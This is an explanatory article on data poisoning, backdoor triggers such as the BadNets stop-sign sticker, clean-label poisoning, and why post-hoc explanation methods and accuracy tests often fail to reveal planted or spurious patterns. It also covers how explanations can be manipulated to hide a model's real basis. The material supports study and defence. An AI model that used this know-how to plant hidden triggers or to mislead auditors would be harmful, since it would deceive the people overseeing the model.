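# Poisoning, backdoors and manipulated explanations in machine learning

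## Background: training data, poisoning and post-hoc explanations

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training examples. The attacker changes some of these, or adds new ones, so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Often the aim is a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be as simple as a sticker in a photograph or an odd phrase in a text. Other attackers leave the training data alone and change the model's internal numbers, or change a single input when the model is used.

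Developers and auditors look for such faults with explanation methods, which are programs that estimate what a model relied on to produce an output. These programs can miss a planted pattern, and an attacker with access to the data, the model or the inputs can often make them attribute the output to something harmless. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces poisoning to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Research on attacking explanations is more recent, but *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) already covered more than 50 papers on it and on related attacks against fairness measures.

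### Fitting a model to examples

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input described by features (the pixels of an image, the words of a message, the columns of a table) and outputs a label or a score. During training, the developer supplies examples with their correct labels and chooses a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from those labels. An algorithm then adjusts the weights until the total loss is small. During deployment, the weights normally stay fixed and the model receives new, unlabeled inputs.

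The loss depends only on how well outputs match labels. Any feature that predicts the labels in the training data can lower it, even if the feature has no real connection to them. Such a feature is a spurious pattern, and it can arise without an attacker. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in an old newsgroup collection. It correctly classified 94% of the held-out messages (those kept back from training), but one of the words it used was "Posting", which comes from the message headers. The word occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The held-out messages came from the same collection and had the same quirk, so relying on the word raised the test accuracy and the test did not reveal the problem.

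Image models can learn shortcuts too. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. They call such shortcuts "natural trojans" because an attacker can exploit them much like a planted trigger. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without a further assumption about the attack, such as that the trigger is the strongest feature present. A defender who has only the data and the model therefore has to assume something about what an attack looks like.

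### Poisoned data, altered inputs and altered weights

To poison a model, an attacker has to get material into its training set. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scraped web pages, open datasets and outside data vendors as the usual routes. Reese and colleagues mention high success rates when attackers poison just 0.005% of the training data. Most documented cases outside the laboratory involve systems that kept learning from whatever people sent them. NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, and attempts around the same time to retrain Google's Gmail spam filter with millions of emails. In another case NIST lists, someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal until the service misclassified it.

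Poisoning attackers differ in which parts of the training data they can change. Some can change labels but not inputs. Others can submit inputs but can't choose the labels, as when antivirus software labels files that strangers upload. Researchers call poisoning under this second restriction "clean-label". According to Zhao and colleagues, most backdoor attacks change both the input and the label.

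Poisoning that simply makes a model worse shows up in routine testing. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model still works well on ordinary inputs. Researchers therefore measure it with two numbers, which *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines in the standard way. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's intended wrong output. The attacker wants both to be high. The attacker normally needs access twice, once to plant the association between the trigger and the wrong output in the training data, and again to present the trigger to the finished model.

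An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to change a model's output or its explanation. The attacker needs access only when the model is in use, so anyone who can submit inputs can attempt one. Such an input normally exploits what the model has already learned and leaves its weights unchanged. Misleading examples in a language model's prompt also leave the weights unchanged. The exception is a service like Tay that trains on the inputs it receives, which means an input can later change the weights.

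Someone with access to the model can also tamper with it directly. Reese and colleagues describe attackers who edit the weights without touching any training data, and others who build the backdoor into the architecture, for example into a standard component that every input passes through. *CatBack* (2025) adds another route, in which malicious code in the training pipeline inserts the trigger into the data as it passes through. These attacks could come from suppliers of ready-made models, contractors who run the training, developers of software libraries, or participants in federated learning, where many parties train one model together and send in their own updates. A company that downloads a model has little chance of checking all of them. Even if a backdoor is found, Reese and colleagues regard removing it completely without damaging the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem.

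### A backdoor with two weights

As a very small example of poisoning, suppose a table has two columns, x₁ and x₂, and a label y. It has n clean rows, half with x₁ = +1 and half with x₁ = −1. In all of them, y = x₁ and x₂ = 0. An attacker adds m poisoned rows with x₁ = −1 and the false label y = +1, and marks them by setting x₂ = 1.

The developer fits the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ by least squares, without an intercept (a constant term), and reads the sign of the result as the answer. On a clean row the error is w₁x₁ − x₁, whose square is (w₁ − 1)² whichever sign x₁ has. On a poisoned row the error is −w₁ + w₂ − 1. The total loss is therefore

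n(w₁ − 1)² + m(w₂ − w₁ − 1)²

Neither term can be negative, and both are zero only when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. Those are the fitted weights for any m of at least 1, so one poisoned row among a million clean ones has the same effect on the weights as a thousand poisoned rows.

Predictions on clean rows have not moved at all. A row with x₁ = −1 and no mark still gets −1, and clean accuracy is 100%. Put the mark on that row and the output becomes −1 + 2 = +1, the opposite answer, so the attack success rate on such rows is also 100%. (A marked row with x₁ = +1 gets 3, which is still positive. The mark pushes everything towards the attacker's label.)

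In practice, developers often add a penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²), which pulls the weights towards zero. If n is large enough to hold w₁ near 1, then w₂ is about 2m/(m + λ), and the mark reverses the answer only when m is greater than λ. A single poisoned row may then be too few. The mechanism is still the same. The mark perfectly predicts the error that x₁ would otherwise make on the poisoned rows, so fitting gives the mark weight.

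### Four ways to explain a model after training

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output produced by a separate method after the model has been trained. This separation lets one method serve many models, but Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK*, a systematization of attacks on explanations, point out that it is also a weakness, because the method's account can diverge from the computation that produced the output, and an attacker can exploit the gap. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually determined the output. Language models can also write self-explanations, their own accounts of why they gave an answer, and these too may be unfaithful.

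Many methods give each input feature an attribution, which is a number for how much that feature contributed to an output, according to that method. For images, software usually displays the attributions as a heat map, also called a saliency map, with brighter regions where the numbers are higher.

**The input gradient.** Simonyan and colleagues introduced this kind of heat map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches it. If S(x) is the model's score for a class, the number for feature i is

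sᵢ = ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

This is the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. The values for single pixels tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, a popular related method, instead uses the feature maps of a late layer. It weights each map by its average gradient, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarser picture.

In the two-weight model, the gradient is (1, 2) on every row, so it reveals the mark even on a clean row. This happens because the model is linear, unlike deep networks. The nonlinear model x₁ + 4·max(0, x₂ − ½) also fits the clean and poisoned rows with no error, but its gradient with respect to x₂ is zero on a clean row and so doesn't reveal the mark.

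**LIME.** The method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed needs no access to the weights, only the ability to put inputs in and read outputs. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. It then makes a large number of artificial neighbours by switching random parts off, asks the model for its output on each, and fits a simple linear model g to the answers. Neighbours close to the original count for more. Formally, LIME looks for the g that minimises

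Σ πₓ(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model being explained, z is a neighbour and z′ lists which parts are on in z. The closeness weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of parts the explanation may include. The weights of the fitted g are the attributions.

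LIME exposed the word "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that where a model curves sharply even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear summary. A limit that matters more for backdoors is that LIME, in the form they describe for text and images, creates neighbours of an input only by switching parts of it off. If the trigger is absent from the input, no neighbour contains it, so LIME cannot reveal the trigger's effect.

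**Shapley values and SHAP.** The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to divide a model's output among features, and called their family of estimates SHAP. Let F be the set of all features, and let v(S) be the output one would expect knowing only the features in the subset S. The attribution of feature i is

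φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|!·(|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ]·[ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change in expected output when feature i is added to the features already known. The factor in front averages those changes over every order in which the features could be added. Lundberg and Lee showed that among explanations that add up contributions, only the Shapley value has all three of these properties: the attributions sum to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when its contribution grows. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so software has to estimate the value from samples or take shortcuts.

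With two features, the whole sum is short enough to write out. For the marked row (−1, 1), the clean rows determine the expected output when a feature is unknown. That output is 0 when neither feature is known, −1 when only x₁ is known, 2 when only x₂ is known, and 1 when both are known. Adding x₂ raises the output by 2 whether it comes first (from 0 to 2) or after x₁ (from −1 to 1), so x₂ gets 2. By the same calculation, x₁ gets −1. For any linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut, which is to multiply the feature's weight by the difference between its value and its mean. Both means are zero on the clean rows, so this is the weight times the value.

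That product is 2 for x₂ on a marked row and 0 on a clean one. An auditor could explain every clean row and see zero beside the mark each time. Those explanations would be correct, because the mark was absent and played no part in the answer. Someone would see the mark's effect only by explaining a marked row, and the attacker decides when marked rows appear. Leaving the poisoned rows in the background data changes this very little. With 10,000 clean rows and 10 poisoned ones, x₂ gets about −0.002 on a clean row, which hardly anyone would investigate.

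**Partial dependence.** The three methods so far are local, meaning that they explain one output at a time. A global method describes the model as a whole. The partial dependence plot, which *How Much Can We See?* (2019) credits to Friedman in 2001, shows how the average output changes with one feature. To get one point on the curve, the analyst replaces that feature's column with a fixed value v in all n rows, runs the model and averages:

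PD(v) = (1/n)·Σ f(v, the other features of row i)

On the clean rows of the small example, the curve for x₂ is 2v. It rises from 0 at v = 0 to 2 at v = 1, which reveals the backdoor. But to see this, the analyst would have to extend the curve to v = 1, a value x₂ never takes in the clean rows. Half the inputs used to compute that point also combine x₁ = +1 with x₂ = 1, which occurs nowhere in the training data, clean or poisoned.

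### The region of real data

This last detail is a general feature of these methods. Real examples fill only a small part of all possible inputs. An image with randomly coloured pixels will practically never look like a photograph, and if the columns of a medical table are picked independently, some patients will be three years old and 180 centimetres tall. That small part is the region of real data, known in the literature as the data manifold.

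Training barely constrains how a model behaves outside its training data. In the small example with no poisoned rows, the loss is n(w₁ − 1)², which does not depend on w₂. A weight of 0, 2 or −50 on the second column therefore fits the data equally well, and the resulting models differ only on inputs the developer has never seen. A model's behavior on those inputs depends on incidental details, such as the starting weights and the penalty, or on an attacker.

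Explanation methods routinely query a model on inputs unlike its training data. LIME greys out patches of a photograph, and partial dependence sets a feature to the same value in every row. When SHAP takes the usual shortcut of treating features as independent, it combines some features of one person with the remaining features of another. *Model Interpretation* (2018) warns that where a fitted model is unreliable beyond its data, the partial dependence plot is unreliable too, and *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models* (2021) adds that strongly correlated features make the problem worse.

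Restricting explanations to realistic inputs has a drawback. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) discusses the marginal plot, an alternative to partial dependence that averages only over rows where the feature actually has the value in question. This avoids the impossible patients but mixes together the effects of correlated features, so a feature with no predictive power can seem to matter. The same choice arises with SHAP. In the poisoned table, the mark occurs only alongside x₁ = −1. If the calculation accounts for this, and poisoned rows are a tiny share of the whole, the marked row's attributions change from −1 and 2 to −0.5 and 1.5, even though the model, row and output are the same. There is probably no neutral way to decide which pair is right, and this leaves room for an attacker. Without changing the model's answer on any realistic input, whoever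 controls its behaviour outside the region of real data can influence explanations that use unrealistic inputs.

### Who can attack what

Baniecki and Biecek classify attacks on explanations by whether they change the data, the model, both, or the explanation itself. Noppel and Wressnegger classify them by whether the attacker can access the input, the model or the whole system, but the two schemes mostly correspond.

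| What the attacker changes | Who could do it | Baniecki and Biecek | Noppel and Wressnegger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, at the time of use | Anyone who submits inputs | Data (adversarial example) | Input manipulation |
| Training examples | Web publishers, dataset contributors, data vendors | Data, or data and model together for a backdoor | Model manipulation, by an indirect route |
| Weights or architecture | Model suppliers, training contractors | Model | Model manipulation |
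| Rows from which an analyst computes a global explanation | Whoever supplies the audit data | Data | No separate class |
| The explanation that users receive | The operator of the service | Explanation | System manipulation |

Baniecki and Biecek also call altering the audit rows "data poisoning". The model never trains on those rows, so the attack falsifies a description of the model without changing the model. This difference in usage may explain why the two works seem to disagree so strongly about poisoning. The 2023 survey lists several poisoning attacks on explanations, while Noppel and Wressnegger, writing a year later about training data, called the relevance of poisoning to explanations an open research question. They knew of a method that surrounds chosen examples with poisoned ones to change their explanations, but thought it took a lot of effort for the few examples it affects.

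Noppel and Wressnegger also classify attacks by aim. An explanation-preserving attack changes the output but keeps the explanation looking normal, to hide the wrong answer. A prediction-preserving attack changes the explanation but keeps the output, which suits an operator who wants to keep a biased model and show respectable reasons for its decisions. A dual attack changes both, for instance to give a wrong answer and mislead the analyst who investigates it. Backdoors can serve all three aims. In 2023, Baniecki and Biecek found no defences that clearly addressed backdoor or poisoning attacks on explanations.

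An auditor who finds a suspicious heat map usually cannot tell whether it is faithful, because nobody knows for certain what the model relied on. Researchers who plant a pattern themselves do know, so they can test whether an explanation reveals it and whether someone can falsify the explanation itself.

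## Marks planted in medical images: can explanations find a false pattern nobody hides?

In the simplest case, a model has learned a spurious pattern and nobody has interfered with the explanation. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagined an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. They wanted to find out whether explanations would help her notice. The scenario was realistic, since another group had shown in 2019 that a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner.

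### Models with a known fault

The experiment used three image collections. The first had 12,282 training X-rays of children's hands, sorted into five stages of development from infancy to post-puberty. The second had 5,778 training X-rays of knees, graded from 0 to 4 for arthritis, and the third had photographs of ten dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues planted a signal in the training images of a single class. The signal was a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand collection, for example, they put the tag on the pre-puberty X-rays.

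A model may fail to pick up a planted signal, so they added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model had put in some other class. They then measured the share that switched to the target class. This share, which they call the spurious score, is practically the attack success rate with the signal as the trigger. They counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals. They trained five models of each kind from different random starting points.

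They then applied three families of explanation. The first was attribution, in four versions: the plain input gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages that gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image; Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one; and Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

The second family works with concepts that the user chooses. For the method they tested, TCAV, the user collects images that show a concept, such as a hospital tag, and images that don't. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by the activity h they produce in one layer of the network, which gives a direction v that stands for the concept. The sensitivity of class k to the concept is

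∇ₕfₖ(h)·v

This is how fast the class score rises as the activity moves in that direction. A radiologist annotated hand X-rays for six anatomical concepts, including the wrist and the finger joints.

The third family ranks training examples by their influence, which is how much the loss on a test image would change if a given training image counted slightly more. The estimate is −∇ℓ(test)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(train), where ℓ is the loss, the gradients are taken over the weights, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. This estimate can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers computed it on a linear model trained to imitate the network.

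### If the tester suspects the tag

An engineer who suspects the tag can pick an X-ray that has one and ask what contributed to the pre-puberty score. For a faulty model, the ideal heat map would highlight the tag and nothing else. Adebayo and colleagues measured how close the real heat maps came with the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the averages for the hand X-rays:

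| Method | Faulty model on tagged images, compared with the ideal map | Clean model on tagged images, compared with the same map | Faulty and clean models compared on untagged images | Faulty model on blurred images, compared with the ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
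| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The results for faulty models in the first column are fairly encouraging, but the heat maps of clean models, which don't use the tag, resemble the tag-only picture almost as much (second column). For dog breeds, the input gradient even came closer to that picture for clean models (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71). A bright tag on a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the tag. Guided Backpropagation came closest to the ideal map, but earlier work had found that methods of its type don't respond to changes in a network's higher layers, so its heat maps may partly trace whatever stands out in the image.

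None of the four methods showed the blur clearly, even on blurred images. (The appendix also lists much higher values for the blur models, from 0.49 to 0.92, on what seems to be the same comparison, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

TCAV was less prone to false alarms. With the tag or the stripes as the concept, its scores separated faulty models from clean ones without implicating the clean ones, but it too struggled with the blur. Influence rankings responded to all three signals, placing more training images with the signal near the top when the test image had it. But people often judge such rankings by the share of top examples that belong to the test image's own class, and this share also rose in the faulty models, which made them look better than the clean ones.

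### If the tester suspects nothing

An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag might look only at X-rays without one. The third column of the table simulates this by comparing the heat maps of faulty and clean models on the same untagged images. High similarity would mean that nothing looks wrong. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods give no sign of an unknown tag, but their numbers are hard to interpret. By their own rule of thumb, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the heat maps differed. But two separately trained networks may produce different heat maps even if neither is faulty, and the main results don't compare clean models with each other, which would settle whether that explains the difference.

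When the researchers tested only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between the scores of faulty and clean models. Someone who checks only the wrist and the finger joints would therefore not learn that a model relies more on a tag. The researchers also tried the first step of ACE, which cuts images into segments and treats these as candidate concepts, so that nobody has to think of the tag. The software isolated the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the examples, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

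Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied within the year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, showing that heat maps of random noise could score 0.965 on the first measure in the table, where perfect heat maps scored 1. As an alternative, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models on simple pictures of shapes, then trained a classifier to identify the faulty ones from their explanations alone. They tested the classifier on 60 models it had not seen. With Integrated Gradients on pictures of 3D shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time, even for images that had no planted signal and belonged to an unrelated class. A person looking at the same heat maps would see nothing unusual. On flat shapes, accuracy for such images was 59% to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

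So explanations can contain traces of a fault that people can't see. But this doesn't show that the engineer could use them to find an unknown fault, because the classifier had learned from 70 faulty models with the same planted signal, while she has one model and no examples of the fault.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves. The participants saw a dog-breed classifier with one type of explanation, or with its predictions only, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using it. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. The median ratings were:

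| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation rated the faulty model 3, compared with 4 for those who saw none. The lower rating shows slightly more caution, but not rejection, and people who saw influential examples also rated the clean model 3. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV scores a named concept, which may be easier to act on than a bright patch in a picture.

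### The horse photographs

Explanations had already exposed a fault that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that feeds a summary of small image patches to a linear classifier. Their average precision for horses was nearly equal, at 81.60% and 80.45% respectively.

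To explain individual outputs they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output and passes it back layer by layer. If zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributes to the input of unit j in the next layer, then the relevance of unit i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ)·Rⱼ

Each unit thus divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, and the pixel values at the end add up to the output. (On the marked row of the two-weight model, this gives −1 for x₁ and 2 for the mark, the same as SHAP.)

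The neural network's heat maps highlighted horses and riders. Those of the Fisher vector classifier often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed it from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Removing the tag made practically no difference to the neural network.

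A "Clever Hans" model gives right answers for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. It is named after a horse that appeared to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on the facial expressions of the people asking the questions, and couldn't answer when he didn't see their faces.

Inspecting heat maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work with a method called SpRAy. It computes heat maps for all the images of a class, shrinks them to a small grid, links each one to its nearest neighbours and looks for clusters. For the Fisher vector classifier, it found four ways of recognising a horse: from the horse and rider, from hurdles and other riding equipment, from the tag in upright photographs, and from the tag in wide ones. It also found a fault in the neural network that the researchers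 had missed when they checked heat maps of all 20 classes by hand. The software padded the borders of images to make them square, and the network had learned to use the mostly plain blue padding around aeroplanes.

### The same fault in models trained without labels

Many developers now start from a network that someone else trained on unlabeled or captioned images, and add a small classifier for their own task. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for spurious patterns in such networks in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

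In one experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 detector from PubMedCLIP, a network trained on radiology images and captions. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. All the COVID images and some of the negative ones came from one collection, while most of the negative images came from another. The detector classified every image from the second collection correctly. On images from the first, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it flagged 40% of the negative images as COVID. To see why, they used BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why a network treats two images as similar. For pairs of COVID X-rays, the similarity came from text annotations on both images. They did not need to suspect the text beforehand or have a record of where the images came from.

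The general-purpose network CLIP similarly relied partly on a logo in the corner of the image to recognize garbage trucks. Adding the logo to every truck image lowered its accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the internal features that responded most to text restored accuracy on those images to 85.0%. Any classifier built on the network can inherit this kind of fault.

Another of their examples, a simple detector of manufacturing defects, is closer to the blur. The detector scores a product photograph by its distance from photographs of good products. Its heat maps mostly highlighted the actual defects, with some relevance spread over the background, and most reviewers would probably have approved the detector. The researchers then broke the explanation down by spatial frequency, which separates coarse shapes from fine grain, and found that the background relevance came mainly from fine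 grain. Switching to a better image-resizing method, which smooths out that grain, raised the share of missed defects from 4% to 26%.

### Discovering a pattern and confirming one

To confirm a suspected pattern, a tester needs a candidate, images that contain it and the class it points to. She can then edit the images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag, instead of relying on explanations alone. A tester who doesn't yet suspect a pattern has to find a candidate first. Explanations made this possible for the horses but mostly didn't for the X-rays, probably because of a few differences between the cases.

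The copyright tag appeared in images that people were already explaining. If a share p of the images contains a mark, the chance that n random images all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a fifth of horse photographs have the tag, 14 photographs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If only 1% have it, 299 are needed. If the mark never occurs in the test images, no number of them is enough. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this case with untagged X-rays.

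The tag was also easier to find because it was a distinct object in a fixed place. A heat map shows where the relevant pixels are, and a person has to work out what about them matters. That is easy for a copyright notice and hard for blur or fine grain, which have no outline. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a case in between. They put a watermark on every photograph in a set of smiling and unsmiling faces, but made it bolder on most of the smiling ones. A heat map highlights the watermark but doesn't show that its boldness matters. A counterfactual explanation can show this, because it makes a small, realistic change to the image that changes the model's answer. In their example, the mouth stayed the same and the watermark became bolder.

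Lapuschkin and colleagues also had the neural network's heat maps for comparison, which showed what a sensible explanation for the same photographs looked like, and they used SpRAy to compare hundreds of heat maps with each other. An engineer with one model and a few heat maps can't make either comparison.

Once a candidate cue has been found, real data can sometimes provide a quick check. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, selects training examples that contain the cue but whose correct label is not the one it suggests. If the model relies on the cue, it will give the suggested label more often on these examples than on ones without the cue. Only cues that pass this check go on to a more demanding test with edited texts. In the planted X-rays, however, the tag appeared only in the pre-puberty class, so a tester would have no such examples and would have to create them by adding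 the tag to images outside that class.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since given newer methods similar tasks, with better results where the planted signal is a distinct event. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to an emotion classifier's training recordings. Their explanation method, which scores the importance of each moment in a recording, located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They argue that this would have exposed the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. That seems plausible if the developer listens to recordings with coughs, but they didn't test it on anyone. The method also gave some importance to a cough when explaining a model trained on the original recordings, though they think that model really was slightly sensitive to it.

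The test in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (September 2026) is closer to real discovery. The researchers planted five kinds of sound, and the classifiers learned to rely on four. The software looks for concepts that recur across many explanations, so nobody has to name the sound in advance. It clearly identified three of the four but described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models that had learned no shortcut. Wind is arguably the audio equivalent of blur, since it has no clear beginning or shape, so the old weakness may remain in a milder form.

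The results for images are less favourable. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy in 2026 on small datasets in which very few images broke the spurious pattern, and found that it struggled with this imbalance and with complex features. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a paper from May 2026, still calls detecting spurious patterns a significant challenge. It reviews work on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features. The autoencoders have helped when the spurious feature was simple, but often fail on data unlike the training data.

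### Are planted marks a fair test?

In nearly all of these tests, the experimenters chose the signal. One could object that few real faults resemble a tag that appears on every image of a class and that the model follows more than 85% of the time. Real models tend to combine several weak cues, some of which are partly related to the label.

The main reply is that the accidental faults people know about are a biased sample. Lapuschkin and colleagues had to edit images to establish what the horse classifier relied on, and they knew what to edit only because they had seen a heat map. Faults that no explanation reveals don't appear among the reported successes. Planted signals avoid this bias. A strong, crude signal should also be easier to find than a subtle one, so failing to find it is stronger evidence against an explanation method than finding it is evidence for it. Some accidental faults,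 including the copyright tag and the text on the COVID X-rays, also look much like the planted ones.

The objection is stronger against the choice of test images. An accidental pattern normally occurs in the held-out data too, as the word "Posting" did. The engineer would then come across tagged X-rays without looking for them, and she would have a reasonable chance of noticing the tag in the heat maps. The pessimistic result for untagged images applies when the audit data comes from a different hospital, or when an attacker planted the pattern and keeps it out of the images auditors see.

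## The stop sign with a sticker: backdoors and the heat maps used to find them

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor that made a network for recognising American road signs read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. They imagined a customer who pays a contractor to train the network. The customer specifies the architecture, receives the weights, and accepts them if the network is accurate enough on images the contractor has never seen.

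### Training a network to misread stop signs

Since the customer fixes the architecture, the contractor can't add a separate sticker detector, so the same weights have to both classify signs and detect the sticker. Gu and colleagues first checked that this was possible with handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened one corner pixel that was always dark in the originals, and gave the copies a false label. They tried all 90 combinations of true digit and false label. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks misread more than 99.9% of the marked digits as the digit on the false label.

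For the road signs they used 8,612 images of stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They pasted a sticker the size of a Post-it note onto copies of the stop signs and relabelled the copies as speed-limit signs. Then they trained a standard detection network on the originals and copies together. They did this with three stickers:

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
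| Clean accuracy, all signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs only | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Attack success rate | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

They also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, although the stickers in its training images had all been added by software.

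The middle row shows that the bomb network lost 12 points on ordinary speed-limit signs, even though the averages look harmless. A customer who checked each class and knew what a clean network scores might have become suspicious, but she couldn't have learned from the numbers that a sticker was involved.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor would survive if someone downloaded the American network and adapted it to Swedish signs. As is common, they kept the early layers, which pick out shapes and colours, and retrained the later ones on clean Swedish images. The adapted network got 74.9% of clean signs right, slightly more than one adapted from a network without the backdoor (72.7%). On signs with the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. The sticker now reduced accuracy in general, a much weaker effect than in the original attack. The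 effect persisted because some neurons in the layers they had kept fired only when a sticker was present. When the researchers amplified these neurons before passing the network on, accuracy fell to 45.1% with the sticker and 68.3% on clean signs.

### Why an accuracy test misses the sticker

Suppose a share q of the test images contains the trigger. If C is the clean accuracy and A the attack success rate, the tester will measure an accuracy of about

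(1 − q)·C + q·(1 − A)

In an ordinary test set q is zero, so A does not affect the result and the tester measures only C. If one image in 10,000 happened to show the right sticker, even a perfect attack would lower the result by at most 0.01 percentage points.

The tester could add stickers herself, but she would have to guess the right one. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has only 784 single pixels to try, but more than 15 billion sets of four pixels. A sticker on a road sign can have any shape, colour or picture.

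### Poison that doesn't look mislabelled

Someone inspecting the training data in *BadNets* could have noticed stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs. Clean-label poisoning removes this clue by leaving the labels unchanged. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) used it to plant backdoors in image networks. Some clean-label attacks don't need a trigger. They slightly alter the poisoned images so that the network's internal representation of them resembles that of one target image, and the network then gives the target the same label as the poisoned images.

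People are bad at spotting such images. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected the results of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had altered features and correct labels. Han and colleagues' own method compares training images with a small set that experts have already confirmed as clean or poisoned, so someone has to find a few poisoned images first. Against attacks on a single target image, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in a standard benchmark while discarding less than 2% of the training data.

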